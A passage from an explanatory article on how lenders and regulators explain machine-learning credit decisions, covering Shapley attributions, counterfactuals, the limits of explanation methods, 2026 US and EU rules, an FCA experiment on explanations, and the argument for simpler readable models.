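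The attribution compares this customer with the average one, who may also have had an accident, so the figure does not mean that a clean record would save £100. It also does not mean that driving history makes up 40% of the premium, or that a clean record would save the customer 40%.

The percentage also depends on the choice of attribution method and output scale, which the customer never sees. For the suspicious tender in the worked example, the price cut accounts for 56% of the total with interventional attribution and 68% with the path-dependent variant, both in log-odds. On the probability scale, the interventional share is 63%.

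Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual, a statement of the smallest change that would have altered the decision, may suit ordinary customers better. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that they would have received the loan with £45,000. Anyone who can run the model can check whether such a statement is true. But it does not identify the main reason for the rejection, because a smaller debt or a longer credit history might also have changed the decision, and the lender chooses which change to mention.

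### Five limitations

For supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation methods in general. They affect exact attributions for boosted trees to different degrees.

| Limitation | For boosted trees |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy: the explanation may not represent the model's actual decision | TreeSHAP's attributions add up exactly to the score, but one number per input cannot show how inputs combine |
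| Instability: small changes in the data can change the explanation drastically | Two almost identical borrowers can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off |
| Inability to generalise: the explanation may not hold for a wider population | A ranking for one group of borrowers may be wrong for another, as with the UK mortgages |
| No ground truth: nobody has an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct | Researchers can plant the answer, but only in artificial data or a model they wrote |
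| Misleading interpretations: a misleading explanation can look plausible | Exact computation gives no protection |

The last limitation is especially serious in supervision, because the bank that wants approval for a model normally also supplies the explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that developers can manipulate a model so that its explanations mislead, and other work finding that explanations fail when the parties have opposing interests. Even without manipulating the model in this way, a bank could make an awkward input look unimportant by choosing convenient background data or merging categories.

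The BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) aims to give supervisors their own tools for checking a model's transparency, fairness and robustness, so they would depend less on the bank's. The BIS Innovation Hub in Hong Kong is working on a prototype with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The partners do not intend to set standards, and banks remain responsible for explaining their models. In August 2026 the BIS still listed the project as ongoing, on a page last updated a year earlier.

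### Guidance for banks in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced general guidance from 2011 with the less demanding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but applies to other AI models, so it covers boosted credit models.

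The agencies mention explanation methods once in their discussion of validation, where they write that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models than evaluating the underlying theory. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face criticism solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

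On the same day, one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), rescinded two more specific documents in a bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026). These were its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a handbook booklet on model risk. Seven months earlier, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that booklet as an example because it included the question of whether a model's level of explainability was appropriate to its use. The OCC also announced that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

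Regulators are still questioning banks about AI. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were pressing banks on the subject. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. The OCC (2026) has also written a framework for its own examiners, which covers credit decisions and fraud detection and uses the administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Its sixteen components include testing, documentation and transparency, but none is named for explainability.

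In its principles of May 2023, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex, and complexity as a reason for closer scrutiny. It also expects banks to tell a model's users about its merits and limitations. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, found that SHAP and feature importance were the explanation methods financial firms used most. Half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies.

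### What an applicant can ask for

Alonso and Carbó explain that under US law, a lender that refuses credit or offers worse terms must in many cases send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. These must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A list of the inputs with the largest attributions towards rejection fits this format well. The inputs on this list can depend on whether the lender compares the applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones.

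European law requires something closer to a description of how the decision was made. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what counts as meaningful information in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low.

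The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the law by telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

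That suggestion fits a counterfactual or a flip test for one person better than a Shapley value. An auditor could calculate both from the same model, but a company that sends only the attributions may not have answered the question in the court's example.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask whoever used it to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems.

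None of these rights guarantees that an explanation will help the person who receives it. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help, in a study for the FCA with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant saw five invented credit applications, had to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision on each, and was paid for every correct answer. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was faulty.

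Participants saw one of four explanations: all the data available to the algorithm, the inputs that mattered most, both, or both plus the exact rule. On average, those who saw only the data judged the decisions best. They were better at noticing faulty logic, such as the algorithm ignoring a relevant fact, but worse at noticing incorrect data. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged worse on average. Belton and colleagues suggest that a description of the rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense. They used a simplified algorithm and caution that the results may not apply in other settings.

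### The case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* summarises the argument for lenders. When a readable model such as a scorecard makes a mistake, anyone can point to the line that caused it. A black box needs a separate explanation that only approximates the model, so the explanation can be wrong even when the decision is right.

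This criticism applies less to exact attributions for trees, because their only approximation is the choice of background cases. But they still summarise one case at a time, whereas a readable model such as Amsterdam's shows how the prediction changes across the full range of an input such as income.

Users of boosted trees reply that greater accuracy means lower losses, and that regulators accept explanations produced afterwards. A lender with £1 billion in loans that loses 60% of each defaulted loan would save £600,000 by cutting its default rate from 3.0% to 2.9%. Borrowers can gain too. Bauer, Franke and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, point out that machine learning gives lenders more information about people with short credit histories, and that explanation rules affect access to credit, competition and prices.

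The reply assumes that the complex model is more accurate. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) tested this on loans from the US lending site Lending Club. The researchers used SHAP on an XGBoost model to choose 10 of about 87 inputs, then fitted readable models to those 10. These performed comparably to the full XGBoost model. Choosing inputs by their attributions is risky in general, because a model can depend on an input whose average attribution is small. Here, the researchers could check the choice directly by measuring how well the new models predicted default.

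Using attributions this way avoids much of the dispute, because the lender relies on them while developing the model and does not need them to explain decisions. The remaining inputs can still be poor evidence, because even a readable model can rely on a proxy or learn from distorted labels, as Amsterdam found.

As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would ask developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under varied conditions. If it performs clearly and significantly better, a supervisor could allow it even though it falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations, provided that the bank adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to shut the model down quickly. For capital calculations, they suggest limiting such models to certain kinds of loan or setting a stricter minimum for the resulting capital. *Trade-offs in Financial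 AI* (2026), based on interviews with twenty finance professionals, argues that budgets, regulation and the speed of decisions also constrain the choice between accuracy and explainability.

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It can therefore use past loans to compare how well an old and a new model rank accepted applicants, but those loans provide little evidence about rejected applicants, whose scores may differ most between the two models.
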